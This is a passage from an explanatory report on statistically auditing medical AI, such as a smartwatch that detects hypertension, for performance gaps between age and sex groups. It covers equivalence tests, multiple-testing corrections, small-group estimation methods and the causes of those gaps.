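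This happens because shuffling evens out the number of cases in each group. The real groups have about 160 and 40 cases, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.09/160 + 0.09/40), or 5.3 points. After shuffling, each group has about 100 cases and the standard error is 4.2 points. Any gap above about 8.3 points therefore counts as significant, although chance produces gaps that large in the real groups about 12% of the time.

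DiCiccio and colleagues fix this by studentising the gap, which means dividing it by its standard error:

1. Calculate the real gap and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels between people.
3. Recalculate both the gap and its standard error in the shuffled groups, and divide again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose result is at least as far from zero as the real one.

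This version gave false alarms in 4.9% of the simulations. A basic bootstrap without studentising gave 10.8%, so they prefer the permutation test.

For sensitivity alone, an auditor can instead shuffle group labels only among people with the condition, which keeps the number of cases in each group fixed. With one result per person, this is a form of Fisher's exact test. This shuffle doesn't solve the problem for the AUROC, because two groups can have equal AUROCs and very different scores.

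Studentising also matters when age is treated as a continuous variable. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a model whose errors were uncorrelated with an age-like variable but varied much more at one end of its scale. FairTest, an earlier auditing tool that doesn't studentise, wrongly reported a correlation in 75% of simulations, while the studentised test did so in 4.3%.

### Showing that a gap is absent

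In the invented data, sensitivity is 92.5% for people under 60 and 90% for people 60 and over, with a p-value of 0.55. This doesn't show that the watch works equally well in both age groups. A study with five cases per group would rarely find a significant gap, no matter how badly the watch performed.

Medical researchers often mistakenly conclude that treatments are equivalent because a test for a difference was not significant. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments, 59 of which made this mistake. Ignoring non-significant gaps can also hide a consistent pattern across studies. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 have a combined p-value of 0.01.

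An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of +5 or more, and another checks whether they rule out −5 or less. Both must succeed to show that the gap is within the margin. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) explains that running both tests at the 5% level amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% at one end.

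| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | p-value for a difference | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, men and women | 0 points | −3.5 to 3.5 | 1.00 | Equivalent |
| Sensitivity, under 60 and 60 or over | 2.5 points | −4.1 to 9.1 | 0.55 | Neither different nor equivalent |
| Sensitivity, men and women | 10 points | 2.7 to 17.3 | 0.016 | Different, but possibly by less than 5 points |

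An auditor should report the comparison by age as inconclusive. If true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, a study needs about 620 cases per group for an 80% chance of proving equivalence with this margin. In a very large study, a gap can be statistically significant but still small enough to count as equivalent, such as a gap of 2 points with an interval from 1 to 3.

For sensitivity by sex, the data show a gap but don't show that it exceeds the margin. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops tests for whether a gap exceeds a tolerance. The tests reject the null hypothesis that the gap lies between zero and the tolerance only if a lower confidence limit for the gap is above the tolerance. Here that limit is 2.7 points, so the data don't show that the invented watch breaks a 5-point rule.

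### Who should set the margin?

The health-care company Anterior used a 5-point margin to audit its own software, which recommends whether an insurer should approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions. The software made errors in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points. Comparing people aged 22 to 50 with those aged 51 or over gave almost the same error rates and interval.

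A 5-point margin is generous when the error rate is about 6%, because one group's error rate could be nearly twice the other's and still fall within it. The results by age and sex would also have passed a 2-point margin, so the conclusion holds up, but a less precise study could have missed a serious gap with the same 5-point margin.

Clinical consequences are a better basis for setting minimum sensitivity and specificity than a round number. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, recommend deriving these minimums from what happens to people after each kind of error. In their example, researchers wanted a rule for deciding which children with a sore throat should get antibiotics. They assumed that 35 of every 100 had a bacterial infection and that no more than 40 should get a prescription. With 85% sensitivity, about 30 prescriptions would go to infected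 children. That left about 10 for the other 65, so specificity had to be at least 85%.

The same reasoning applies to a gap. Among 1,000 women, of whom 16% have hypertension, a 5-point drop in sensitivity means 8 more missed cases, and a 5-point drop in specificity means 42 more false alarms. If nine false alarms do as much harm as one detection does good, 42 false alarms are about as bad as 4.7 missed cases. The margin should then be tighter for sensitivity than for specificity.

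As well as a margin for the gap, the test needs a minimum performance for each group, because a watch that misses half of all cases in both sexes would pass an equivalence test. Korevaar and colleagues require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum. With a minimum sensitivity of 80%, the invented watch would pass for men, whose interval starts at 90%, but fail for women, whose interval starts at 76%.

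Makers benefit from a wide margin, so they shouldn't set it alone. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* points out that patients and clinicians may disagree about which difference matters. Ideally, clinicians who treat the condition and people from the affected groups would agree on the margin, and the auditor would publish it with its reasons before seeing any results. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests a check: researchers who would call an improvement of a certain size important can't reasonably dismiss a gap of the same size.

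Axelsson also warns that a badly run trial makes equivalence easier to show. Similarly, a less accurate reference standard can make the invented watch look fairer in an audit. Suppose 20% of the people whom the cuff labels hypertensive are actually healthy, and the watch alerts 10% of healthy people. Its measured sensitivity would fall to 70% in women and 78% in men, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8.

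Acceptable gaps can also add up to an unacceptable one. If sensitivity falls by 4 points from the youngest age band to the middle one, and by another 4 to the oldest, each step is within a 5-point margin, but the gap between the youngest and oldest is 8 points. The auditor should test the youngest band against the oldest directly.

### Testing many groups

With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

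The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 p-value threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many gaps. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with eight comparisons, compares them in turn with 0.05/8, 0.05/7, 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit.

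The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups that an audit flags. With eight p-values, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8, and so on. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. The table applies both methods to eight invented p-values.

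| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.021 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.78 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, an auditor would flag five groups. Bonferroni flags one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

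A serious objection to strict corrections for multiple comparisons in a safety audit is that they miss more real harm while reducing false alarms. With 199 cases per group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, that chance falls to about 41%. A maker could also weaken an audit by adding unnecessary comparisons.

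This could easily happen with the invented watch. Suppose the audit runs four tests, comparing sensitivity and specificity by sex and by age, and three of the p-values are large. The smallest, 0.016, is above Holm's first limit of 0.0125 and also fails Benjamini–Hochberg. The audit would then report no significant gaps, even though the watch missed cases in women three times as often as in men.

How strict a test should be depends on the consequences of its result. Tang and colleagues distinguish formally declaring that a model has broken a rule, where a false accusation is harmful, from early screening, where missing a gap may be worse. Their screening tests accept more false alarms close to the tolerance in order to detect more real violations. For a health sensor, a reasonable plan is to use Holm's method for the few comparisons named in advance, control the false-discovery rate for the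 exploratory ones, and report every group's estimate and interval whether or not the group passes.

A maker who claims that a watch works equally well in all eight groups has to pass all eight equivalence tests. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, because each extra test makes passing harder. But if a perfectly fair watch has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 17% chance of passing them all, so the study has to be large.

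An auditor can do more than declare a gap real or dismiss it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes four responses: fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or take no action for now. The rule for choosing among them considers the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a threshold, the width of its interval and the number of cases in the group. In the paper's simulations, this rule reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. For the invented watch, the right response is to collect more data from women with hypertension, because the estimated gap is large enough to matter but 80 cases are too few to establish its size.

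### Guarantees for many groups at once

Holm's method works with p-values and ignores any overlap between groups such as "women" and "women over 60". Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for every group simultaneously and take the overlap into account. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Resample the test data with replacement.
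2. For each group, calculate how far the resampled gap is from the original one, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record only the largest of these deviations.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that 95% of the recorded deviations stay below.
5. Use this value, rescaled for each group, to set that group's confidence limit.

Because the cut-off comes from the worst group in each draw, all the limits hold at once with about 95% probability, but the intervals are wider. With eight separate groups, two-sided intervals extend about 2.7 standard errors from the estimate instead of 1.96.

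Cherian and Candès use these limits to certify that a model performs adequately in a group. To flag groups with a problem, they use Benjamini–Hochberg, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They tried flagging on data from 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, which predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with false-positive rates more than 5 points above average, and allowed an expected 10% of flags to be wrong. The method flagged nearly every group under 25.

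The guarantees are exact only in large samples. In one set of simulations, limits that should have held 90% of the time did so in 81% to 84% of trials with 100 or 200 observations, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The method also assumes independent observations, so a sensor audit would have to resample people instead of windows. Cherian and Candès provide the method in a free Python package, fairaudit.

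### What meval does

The toolbox meval, by Sutariya and Petersen, combines several of these methods. The user supplies a table of predictions, true diagnoses and attributes such as age and sex, chooses the metrics, and gets an interactive report. For the AUROC, meval uses DeLong intervals. These are unreliable for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups in which the model perfectly separates people with and without the diagnosis, so meval uses Newcombe's formula there. It can bootstrap intervals for other metrics. It tests significance with the studentised permutation test and applies Holm's correction.

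In meval, the user limits the number of groups by setting a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. The software then ranks the groups by p-value and by the size of the gap, adds the two ranks, and displays the groups that rank highest overall. This prevents tiny groups with extreme estimates, or huge groups with trivial gaps, from dominating the display.

One weakness of the toolbox is that it compares each group only with people who differ on every attribute that defines the group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leaves out everyone else. In the earlier example of a watch that is fair by age and by sex but not by the two combined, the toolbox would compare older women with younger men (70% each) and younger women with older men (90% each), so none of its tests would find a gap.

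*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* instead compares each group with everyone outside it. For the same watch, with equal numbers of cases in the four groups, this would compare 70% in older women with 83% in everyone else. An auditor who uses meval for age and sex should add this comparison or test the interaction.

Sutariya and Petersen designed meval for medical images, and they list separating the effects of different causes as future work. Their paper doesn't describe an equivalence test. It also doesn't describe a way to group recordings from the same person, so anyone using meval on watch data should first reduce each wearer's windows to a single result.

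## What can be done when a subgroup is too small?

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people from the small group. Enlarging the whole study is a slow way to do this, because most new participants come from groups that are already large. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, give an example in which one group makes up 20% of participants, 20% of each group has the condition, and the model's sensitivity is 95% for one group and 90% for the other. A study would need at least 96,000 people to have a 95% chance of measuring the gap in sensitivity to within one percentage point. By the usual sample-size formula, recruiting equal numbers from both groups would cut this to about 53,000.

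Oversampling a group, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of users would call for, distorts the overall estimate. The hypothetical watch in the section on age bands detected hypertension in 829 of the 930 people under 75 who had it (89%) and 38 of the 70 aged 75 or over (54%), for an overall rate of 86.7%. Suppose a second study also includes 1,000 people with hypertension, but 300 of them are 75 or over.

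| Age | Share of users with hypertension | Cases in study | Detected | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 93% | 700 | 624 | 0.93 / 0.70 = 1.33 |
| 75 and over | 7% | 300 | 163 | 0.07 / 0.30 = 0.23 |

Without weights, overall sensitivity is 787 / 1,000, or 78.7%, although the watch hasn't changed. Weighting each age band by its share of users restores the original figure:

$$0.93 \times \frac{624}{700} + 0.07 \times \frac{163}{300} = 86.7\%$$

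The 95% interval for the older band shrinks from about ±12 points to ±6, while the overall interval widens only from ±2.1 to ±2.2, which is a very good trade for an auditor who cares about older wearers.

The age shares used to weight sensitivity must describe users who have the condition, and those used to weight specificity must describe users who don't. The weights correct only the mix of ages, so if the extra older participants all come from a heart clinic, they may still differ from older people who bought a watch.

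### Partial pooling

If recruiting more people isn't possible, an auditor can use data from other groups to help estimate performance in the small one. Suppose a watch detects 8 of 12 cases in women aged 80 or over (67%), while the average across similar groups is 85%. The Wilson interval for 8 of 12 runs from 39% to 86%, so the result is consistent with both a serious failure and average performance.

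Partial pooling moves the group's result toward the average. Herlihy and colleagues derive one version, called empirical Bayes:

$$\text{estimate} = m + \frac{V}{V + SE^2}\,(z - m)$$

Here *z* is the group's own result, *m* is the average, *SE* is the standard error of *z*, and *V* is the true variance between groups. The fraction is the weight on the group's own data. It is close to 1 if the group is large or groups differ a lot, and close to 0 if the group is tiny or all groups are alike.

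With 12 cases and the variance implied by 85% sensitivity, *SE*² is 0.85 × 0.15 / 12 = 0.0106. If true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, *V* is 0.0025 and the weight is 0.19. The estimate is 85 − 0.19 × 18.3 = 81.5%. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the variation between groups and on the group's size.

| Standard deviation between groups | Estimate from 8 of 12 | Estimate from 80 of 120 |
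|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 84% | 80% |
| 5 points | 82% | 72% |
| 10 points | 76% | 68% |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for 8 of 12 narrows to 73–90%, less than half as wide as before. If the women resemble the other groups, the typical error falls from about 10 points to 4.5.

If the groups don't perform similarly, partial pooling makes the estimate worse. Suppose the watch's true sensitivity in these women is 60%. The pooled estimate would average 80%, with a typical error of 20 points, compared with 14 points for the estimate from their data alone. Even if the watch had missed all 12 cases, the pooled estimate would be 69%.

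Partial pooling also needs an estimate of how much performance varies between groups, which usually comes from the same data. In the earlier example of four age bands with sensitivities from 85% to 95%, the correction by Lum and colleagues gave an estimate of zero. Partial pooling would then report 90% in every band and no gap. Sensitivity might really be the same in every band, but four small bands don't provide enough data to establish that.

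The method has a long history in medicine. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that both statisticians and regulatory guidance have proposed it for comparing a drug's effects across subgroups. But its intervals can be too narrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) used educational test scores to compare a standard version with one that adapts how much it borrows. The standard version gave somewhat more accurate estimates, but the adaptive one had wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

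### Structured regression

A simple average ignores the fact that some groups are more alike than others. Men over 80 and women in their seventies probably tell us more about women over 80 than men in their thirties do. Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, builds this in. For an audit by age and sex, their model of a group's true performance would be

$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{sex}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{sex, age}} + \boldsymbol{\theta}_x \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}}_a$$

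The first term is common to everyone. The next two are shared by all groups of the same sex or the same age, and the fourth is specific to one combination of age and sex. The last term uses group averages of other characteristics, such as the number of hospital stays in the past year.

This model has more coefficients than there are groups, so the fit needs a penalty. Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

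$$\sum_a \frac{(\mu_a - Z_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where *Z*ₐ is the separate estimate for group *a* and *σ*ₐ² is its variance. The first sum penalises estimates that stray from the data, especially in large groups. The second penalises every coefficient other than *θ*₀ and sets many of them to exactly zero. If *λ* is 0, the method returns the separate estimates. If *λ* is very large, every group gets the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose *λ* by ten-fold cross-validation, keeping the mix of groups the same in each fold.

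Small groups also give poor estimates of their own variance. The method therefore assumes that *σ*ₐ² equals a common variance divided by the group's size, and estimates that common variance from all groups together.

Herlihy and colleagues use a two-stage procedure to compute intervals, because the lasso biases its estimates by design and ordinary bootstrap intervals would be too narrow. The lasso first selects coefficients, and a second regression then penalises only those the lasso did not select. They get the interval by repeating both stages on data rebuilt from resampled residuals (the differences between fitted and observed values).

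They tested the method on hospital records of people with diabetes, using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. They treated the values from all 73,988 admissions as the true ones, then drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six metrics for 32 groups defined by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately. The improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer, though the paper shows it only in charts and doesn't state its size. Two simpler methods, empirical Bayes and the related James–Stein estimator, did about as well.

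Certainty improved less. Intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. That is equivalent to having at most 56% more data, so a group of 12 would be about as informative as one of 19. For the miss rate, the intervals were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues could not detect differences between groups. They attributed this to the small sample, not to equal performance across groups.

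Their second test used the error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender appeared to have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first. Structured regression on sensor data therefore still needs to count people, rather than windows of data, as the independent observations.

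*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach. It also has shared effects for sex and age and a separate effect for each combination, but it uses a smoother penalty and doesn't need cross-validation. It gave more accurate estimates than structured regression on hospital and census data, mostly in small groups, and had a smaller advantage on speech data. It can also use group averages from other organisations that have tested the same model, so a clinic could use a watch maker's results by age and sex alongside its own.

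Khodak and colleagues warn that such methods bias estimates toward "less disparity" and can make a model look fairer than it is. This is a serious drawback in an audit, where the group of most interest is the one that might differ from the others.

### Modelling the scores

A yes-or-no alert discards information, because a person with the condition counts as missed whether they score just below the threshold or far below it. In *Model-based metrics* (2021), Miller, Gatys and their Apple colleagues instead model how scores are distributed among people with and without the condition, depending on age, sex and other characteristics, and calculate the metrics from the fitted distributions. For example, if scores among older women with hypertension are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of 50 gives a sensitivity of 84%.

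In simulations of heart-disease risk and in tests on hospital data, using one model to estimate performance across all groups was usually more accurate than estimating it separately for each group, especially for small groups. But a model that simply added up the effects of age, sex and race did worse than separate estimates when those effects interacted. To detect such failures, Miller and colleagues check whether the model predicts scores it wasn't fitted to better than a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores does. If the histogram does better, they advise revising the model or returning to separate estimates.

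This check may not help for very old wearers. A dozen people over 80 are too few to show a different pattern in their scores, so the model could extend a trend from people in their seventies. The intervals were also slightly too narrow in the original tests, and Herlihy and colleagues found them much too narrow in their own tests.

### Wearers without a reference measurement

A watch maker may have model scores from millions of wearers but cuff readings from only a few thousand. Ji and colleagues use the people with a reference measurement to estimate, for each group, how likely the condition is at each score. They then use these probabilities to estimate how many cases the model detects and misses among everyone else. Each group's calibration curve is estimated partly from the other groups' data, much as in partial pooling.

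With 200 reference labels, the method reduced the average error in estimating a neural network's sensitivity gap from 16.3 points to 4.3 for sex in census data, and from 16.8 to 4.8 for age in bank data. But its intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because the calibration curves had the wrong shape, which adding more unlabelled people can't correct.

Borrowing a figure from younger people could hide the failure an auditor is looking for. Suppose 1,000 people over 80 wear the watch. It alerts 300 of them, of whom 270 have hypertension. Among younger people who get no alert, 10% have hypertension. If the calibration for the oldest group borrows that figure, it implies 70 missed cases and a sensitivity of 270 / 340 = 79%. If the true figure for the oldest group is 30%, the watch has missed 210 cases, 140 more than the calibration implies, and its sensitivity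 is 56%.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, criticise the method because its results can be biased but very precise. Their alternative also predicts the missing diagnoses, but it fits the prediction formula separately for each group and always includes both the score and the alert as inputs. This makes the errors average out in large samples even if the formula is wrong. In two audits with real medical data, it roughly halved the variance, which is like doubling the number of reference measurements. But it requires enough labelled people in every group, and they must be chosen at random from the same population as the unlabelled people, so a few healthy volunteers over 80 would not meet either requirement.

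### Synthetic people

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on the test data, use it to create artificial members of a small group, and measure performance on them. Across groups defined by two attributes, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for real test data alone. These results leave out groups with fewer than 100 people.

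The size of the errors depends heavily on which synthetic data generator is used. In a comparison by race, the best one had errors of 3 points or less in four groups but 17.6 points in the fifth, and two others had errors of 16 to 38 points. When van Breugel and colleagues reduced groups to fewer than 10 people, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide. They advise collecting more real data in such cases.

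The method is mainly for tables of characteristics such as age and blood pressure. For a watch, the generator would have to produce realistic pulse waves together with the correct diagnosis. If it was trained on data from only a few people over 80, it may produce a pulse wave like a 70-year-old's and label it as an 85-year-old's. A watch could do well on thousands of these generated pulse waves and still perform poorly on real people over 80.

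### Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

None of these methods works for every group. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, show how to report a question when there is too little data to answer it. They tested two published models, SAMIL and PanEcho, that detect a narrowed aortic valve from ultrasound scans of the heart. The data included three overlapping sets of test scans, so each group has three counts.

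| Group | Scans in each test set | SAMIL, AUROC (95% interval) | PanEcho, AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53, 54, 46 | 0.98 (0.89–1.00) | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) |
| Men | 67, 65, 74 | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) | 0.91 (0.77–0.98) |
| Latino patients | 4, 8, 3 | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) |

The last row shows how widely a metric can vary when a group is very small. PanEcho's AUROC in Latino patients was 1.00 in two test sets and 0.00 in the third, which had three scans.

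Both models did slightly better in women, but the difference was not significant. Feeney and colleagues concluded that there was "insufficient evidence" of validity by sex, race or ethnicity, rather than that the models work equally well for both sexes. They left open whether more data would remove the difference or increase it. They did not test performance by age. They printed the number of scans beside each result, put a dash where they couldn't calculate a result, and called the analysis exploratory. They also recommend actively recruiting people from small groups, since random sampling would add few people from those groups.

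### Choosing between the options

An auditor who can't recruit more people could use the following rule, with a minimum sensitivity fixed in advance.

1. Calculate the group's own interval. If it lies entirely above or entirely below the minimum, report the separate estimate and the verdict.
2. If the interval includes the minimum, borrow from other groups, but only if there is a reason to expect similar performance. Accept the answer only if it stays the same when the assumed standard deviation between groups is doubled. Publish the separate estimate beside the pooled one.
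3. Otherwise, declare the question unanswered and state how many people the group contained.

If the watch must detect at least 80% of hypertension cases, the 70 cases in people aged 75 or over are enough to show that it fails for them, without borrowing data from other groups. Their interval runs from 43% to 66%. For the 12 women aged 80 or over, the interval from their own data, 39% to 86%, includes the minimum. Pooling doesn't change this, since the interval becomes 73% to 90% if the standard deviation between groups is 5 percentage points, and 62% to 90% if it is 10. The report should therefore include a statement such as "The watch detected hypertension in 8 of 12 women aged 80 or over. This is too few to establish whether it works adequately for them."

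## Why does performance differ, and does the cause change the verdict?

A statistical test can show that a watch misses more hypertension in women than in men, but not why. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give two possible explanations. The model may perform worse in a group than it could with ideal training, or the best achievable performance may be lower in that group. They build on Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, who split each group's error into three parts:

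$$\text{error} = \text{bias} + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is error from a model that is too simple or rigid to fit the group. Variance is error from which people happened to be in the training data, and shrinks as more people are added. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. An audit can also measure a gap that isn't real if the reference standard is wrong more often in one group.

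### The signal itself

Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse wave. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* found that a ring picks up these changes about as well as a fingertip sensor.

A signal can be different without being worse. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) measured wrist PPG in 1,142 people at rest. Two of its three measures of signal quality rose with age, and the third, which reflects blood flow, did not. Posture had a large effect, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.6 decibels lying down and 9.0 standing with the arm hanging, roughly a ninefold difference.

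*Sensor for sports applications* (Ju, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of older people walking and reaches a less favourable conclusion about people over 85. It describes flatter pulse waves, weaker skin-conductance responses, and shorter, slower steps that flatten the peaks in accelerometer data. Both findings could be right, because participants in the wrist study averaged about 45 years old and very few can have been over 85.

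Hormones can also make a task harder. Petersen and colleagues point out that women's hormone levels fluctuate more than men's, which makes some diagnoses less certain when the model has no hormone measurements.

To test whether poor signals cause a gap, an auditor can compare groups using only windows of similar quality, recorded in the same posture. If noise is responsible, the gap should shrink. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Age-associated photoplethysmographic features across systolic blood pressure strata*, used a similar design to study age. They compared the pulse waves of people under and over 65 within four bands of blood pressure, so that differences in blood pressure were less likely to be mistaken for effects of age.

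### Too few training examples

If a group has too few training examples, the model's error in that group should fall as examples are added. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting a learning curve for each group and fitting

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

where *n* is the number of training examples from the group and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose an auditor retrains a model on samples of increasing size.

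| Examples from each sex | Error in women | Error in men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 10.4% | 9.6 points |
| 2,000 | 17.0% | 10.2% | 6.8 points |
| 4,000 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited (*δ*) | 14.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 points |

More data would remove over half of the original gap, but removing the last 4 points would require a better model or better inputs. Real curves are less regular, and Chen and colleagues warn that *δ* is often hard to estimate from the amounts of data available.

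Training on equal numbers of women and men may not remove a gap, though many developers assume it will. In the ECG study by Hsieh and colleagues, a model trained only on men worked about equally well in both sexes. Petersen and colleagues report that chest X-ray models trained only on women still performed worse in women for some diseases, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image.

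Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when balancing groups in the training data helps. They trained existing models further on datasets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. They propose that balance matters more when the model's internal representations of the two groups are further apart. Their experiments used images and text, so the idea still needs testing on sensor data.

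### A cardiac study whose remedies failed

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tested several remedies for a performance gap between women and men. They used clinical and laboratory measurements, such as blood creatinine, rather than recordings from wearable sensors. They used one dataset, covering 299 people with heart failure, to predict who would die, and the other to detect coronary artery disease.

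To balance the data, Straw and colleagues created artificial women by interpolating between the records of real ones.

| Dataset and training data | Cases missed in women | Cases missed in men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, original | 36% | 28% |
| Heart failure, balanced | 85% | 67% |
| Coronary disease, original | 25% | 13% |
| Coronary disease, balanced | 5% | 12% |

Balancing more than doubled the gap in the heart-failure data and reversed it in the coronary data. Removing sex from the inputs left a gap of 12.5 points in the coronary data. A method that penalises unequal errors during training reduced the coronary gap from 28 points to 19, but overall accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. The same method barely changed the gap in the heart-failure data.

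The study is weaker evidence about balance than it appears from these numbers. Only 34 women in the heart-failure data died, so the original gap of 7.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points. The published p-values are much smaller than this interval would imply because they were calculated as if 100 reruns on the same people were separate evidence.

The artificial women may also have ended up in the test data. The balanced heart-failure training set had 272 records, which is 70% of 388, and 388 is twice the number of men. This suggests that the researchers added the artificial women before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some of the "women" in the test set would then be blends of women the model had trained on, which could explain the very low miss rate in the coronary data.

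Straw and colleagues acknowledge that artificial records give the model no new information. Their study is a good reason not to rely on such records, but it can't show whether recruiting more women would have helped.

### Milder or different disease

A group's cases may be harder to detect because they are milder or look different. Straw and colleagues note that women with heart failure tend to be older than men with it, and their hearts pump out a larger share of their blood at each beat. A model that relies mainly on signs of weak pumping would therefore miss more women. Older people are also more likely to have several diseases at once, which can obscure the one a model is meant to detect.

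Differences in disease can also distort errors in a numeric output. *Sleep Apnea Detection on a Wireless Multimodal Wearable Device Without Oxygen Flow* (2025) reports that a model estimating how often breathing was disturbed made larger errors in older people (p = 0.046). When the researchers excluded five people whose true and predicted values were both zero, the p-value rose to 0.098. They concluded that the trend arose mostly because apnoea was scarce among younger patients. That is plausible, but the two p-values are not very different, and excluding people also makes a real trend harder to detect.

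### Errors in the reference standard

Suppose a watch has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at every age, and 40% of people in each age group have hypertension. The cuff misclassifies 2% of younger people and 10% of older people at random. Measured sensitivity in the older group is then

$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.06 \times 0.1}{0.36 + 0.06} = 79\%$$

because 6 of every 42 people whom the cuff labels hypertensive are actually healthy. In the younger group, measured sensitivity is 88%. The audit would report a 9-point gap although the watch works equally well for both groups. This could happen in real data, since Petersen and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which labelling errors were most common in the oldest patients.

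Systematic label errors are worse because they can hide a failure. Straw and colleagues report that the standard criteria for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, miss one in five heart attacks in women. If those criteria supplied the labels, a model would learn to miss the same heart attacks, and an audit using the same labels would count those misses as correct.

The best check is to repeat the measurement with a more accurate method in a random sample from each group. The sleep-apnoea study instead compared the model's errors on recordings labelled by each of the two technicians, and found no difference. This comparison can detect a careless technician, but not a mistake that both make.

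### Missing data and wear time

People who wear a device less give it less data to average. Suppose a woman's daily hypertension scores average 10 points above the alert threshold, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 16 days of data, the standard error of her average is 5 points, and she has a 98% chance of an alert. With 4 days, the standard error is 10 points and the chance falls to 84%. If older people wore the watch for fewer days, sensitivity would be lower for them even if their signals were just as clear.

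An auditor can test whether having unequal amounts of data contributes to the gap by randomly discarding days until everyone has the same number, then recalculating the gap. This doesn't correct for which days are missing, for example if people take the watch off when they feel ill. Filling in missing values is also risky, and *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* points out that researchers have paid little attention to how it affects performance gaps.

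### One threshold for different scores

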